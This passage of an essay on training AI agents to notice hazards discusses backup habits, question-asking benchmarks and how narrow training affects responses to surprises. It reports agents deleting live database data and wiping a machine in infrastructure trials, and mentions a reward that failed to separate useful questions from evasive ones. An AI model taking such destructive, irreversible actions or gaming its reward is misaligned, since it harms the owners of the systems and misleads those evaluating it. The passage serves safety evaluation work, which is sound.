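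Training makes recognition a greater problem because the agent meets the designer's hazards thousands of times. If the view at risk always has an important-sounding name, the agent can learn to respond to the name. Some harmless versions should therefore include a view that has an important-sounding name but that its owner has already agreed to lose. The designer should also reserve some kinds of hazard for testing only.

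### Habits and unfamiliar situations

Designers cannot test every combination of dangers, because an environment with 20 details that can each be safe or dangerous has more than a million combinations, and real environments have far more details. *InfraBench* (2026), an evaluation of agents that repair computing infrastructure, reports three destructive actions on file systems from a review of 515 logged trials. They included deleting live data from one copy of a distributed database and wiping a machine so that it would rejoin the system after a network fault. Few designers would think to include either danger in a test. The researchers also warn that a trial without such a finding was not necessarily safe.

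One answer is that the agent needs only reliable habits, not insight into the danger. An agent that always makes a restorable backup is protected against errors that neither it nor its designer foresaw, and the shop's owner has no reason to care whether it understood why the backup was useful. Insight is not sufficient either. Lin and colleagues had models both judge proposed actions and carry out tasks. Three combinations of model and harness judged at least 95% of a set of cases correctly but completed at most 52% of the same cases when they had to investigate and act. This gap overstates the difference between knowing and doing, because completing a case required more than judgement. In a balanced comparison of decisions alone, the gap was 5 to 22 points for most combinations, and one combination did better when it acted.

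This defence of habits is strong for protective acts, as long as the habit covers whatever gets damaged. A habit of backing up the table named in the command would not save the view `tax_report`, because `pg_dump -t customers_v1` doesn't copy it, but backing up the whole database would. A backup can't undo a password leak, and leaks of secrets made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed.

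A habit of informative acts has to include responding to what the agent finds, so it matters whether a trained response carries over to new situations. There is some encouraging evidence about asking questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removes or obscures three to five essential facts in each of 300 database and software tasks. A simulated colleague supplies a fact only if the agent asks about it specifically. The agent receives an F1 score, in which recall is the share of gaps it asks about and precision is the share of its questions that concern a gap.

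An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, with a precision of 8%, scores only 14.5%. Among four frontier models, the best score was 57.5% on database tasks and 41.1% on software tasks.

They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. It earned 0.3 for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a further reward at the end based on the share of gaps it had found. Because the designers know where the gaps are, this reward can distinguish useful questions from evasive ones, which Cursor's reward for Composer failed to do. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa, but by less than training on the same kind of task.

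Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, and not just rules for one domain. The model may instead have learned a habit of asking a few specific questions, which would transfer equally well because every task in both domains contained several gaps. The rewards for single questions alone make a guess worthwhile whenever it has more than a one in four chance of hitting a gap. Tasks with nothing missing would help tell the two explanations apart, because an agent that had learned to detect gaps would ask nothing.

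Other evidence suggests that training can make agents less responsive to surprises. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions where agents could see them in three benchmarks. In 97.54% of attempts at AppWorld tasks, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that returns the solution, but it used the command in 0.53% of attempts. This low rate doesn't prove that the agent failed to understand the command, since it may have had good reason to avoid something that resembles cheating.

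A comparison of two versions of another model is more informative for this question. The researchers fine-tuned one on AppWorld tasks and the other on a broader range of terminal tasks, then ran both on AppWorld:

| Fine-tuning | Success in one attempt | Used the solution in one attempt | Used the solution at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld tasks | 44.2% | 3.7% | 26.9% |
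| Broader terminal tasks | 34.5% | 6.3% | 41.5% |

The narrower training made the model better at its usual tasks but less likely to use an unexpected solution, even though it came across the solution slightly more often. Engländer and colleagues trained for task success by imitation, and ignoring a solution is not the same as ignoring a danger. But an agent trained on thousands of deletions with the same backup command and the same kind of hazard could similarly become less likely to respond to something unexpected.

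A designer can test whether an agent's caution generalizes by comparing its response to familiar and unfamiliar hazards. Suppose an agent trained on previews that list an endangered view has a response of 0.85 to new previews of that kind. The designer then tests it on a preview that lists far more rows than the owner mentioned and on one that names the wrong server. A response of 0.8 to these would indicate that the habit has carried over to dangers the agent wasn't trained on, while 0.2 would indicate that it has mainly learned to look out for views.
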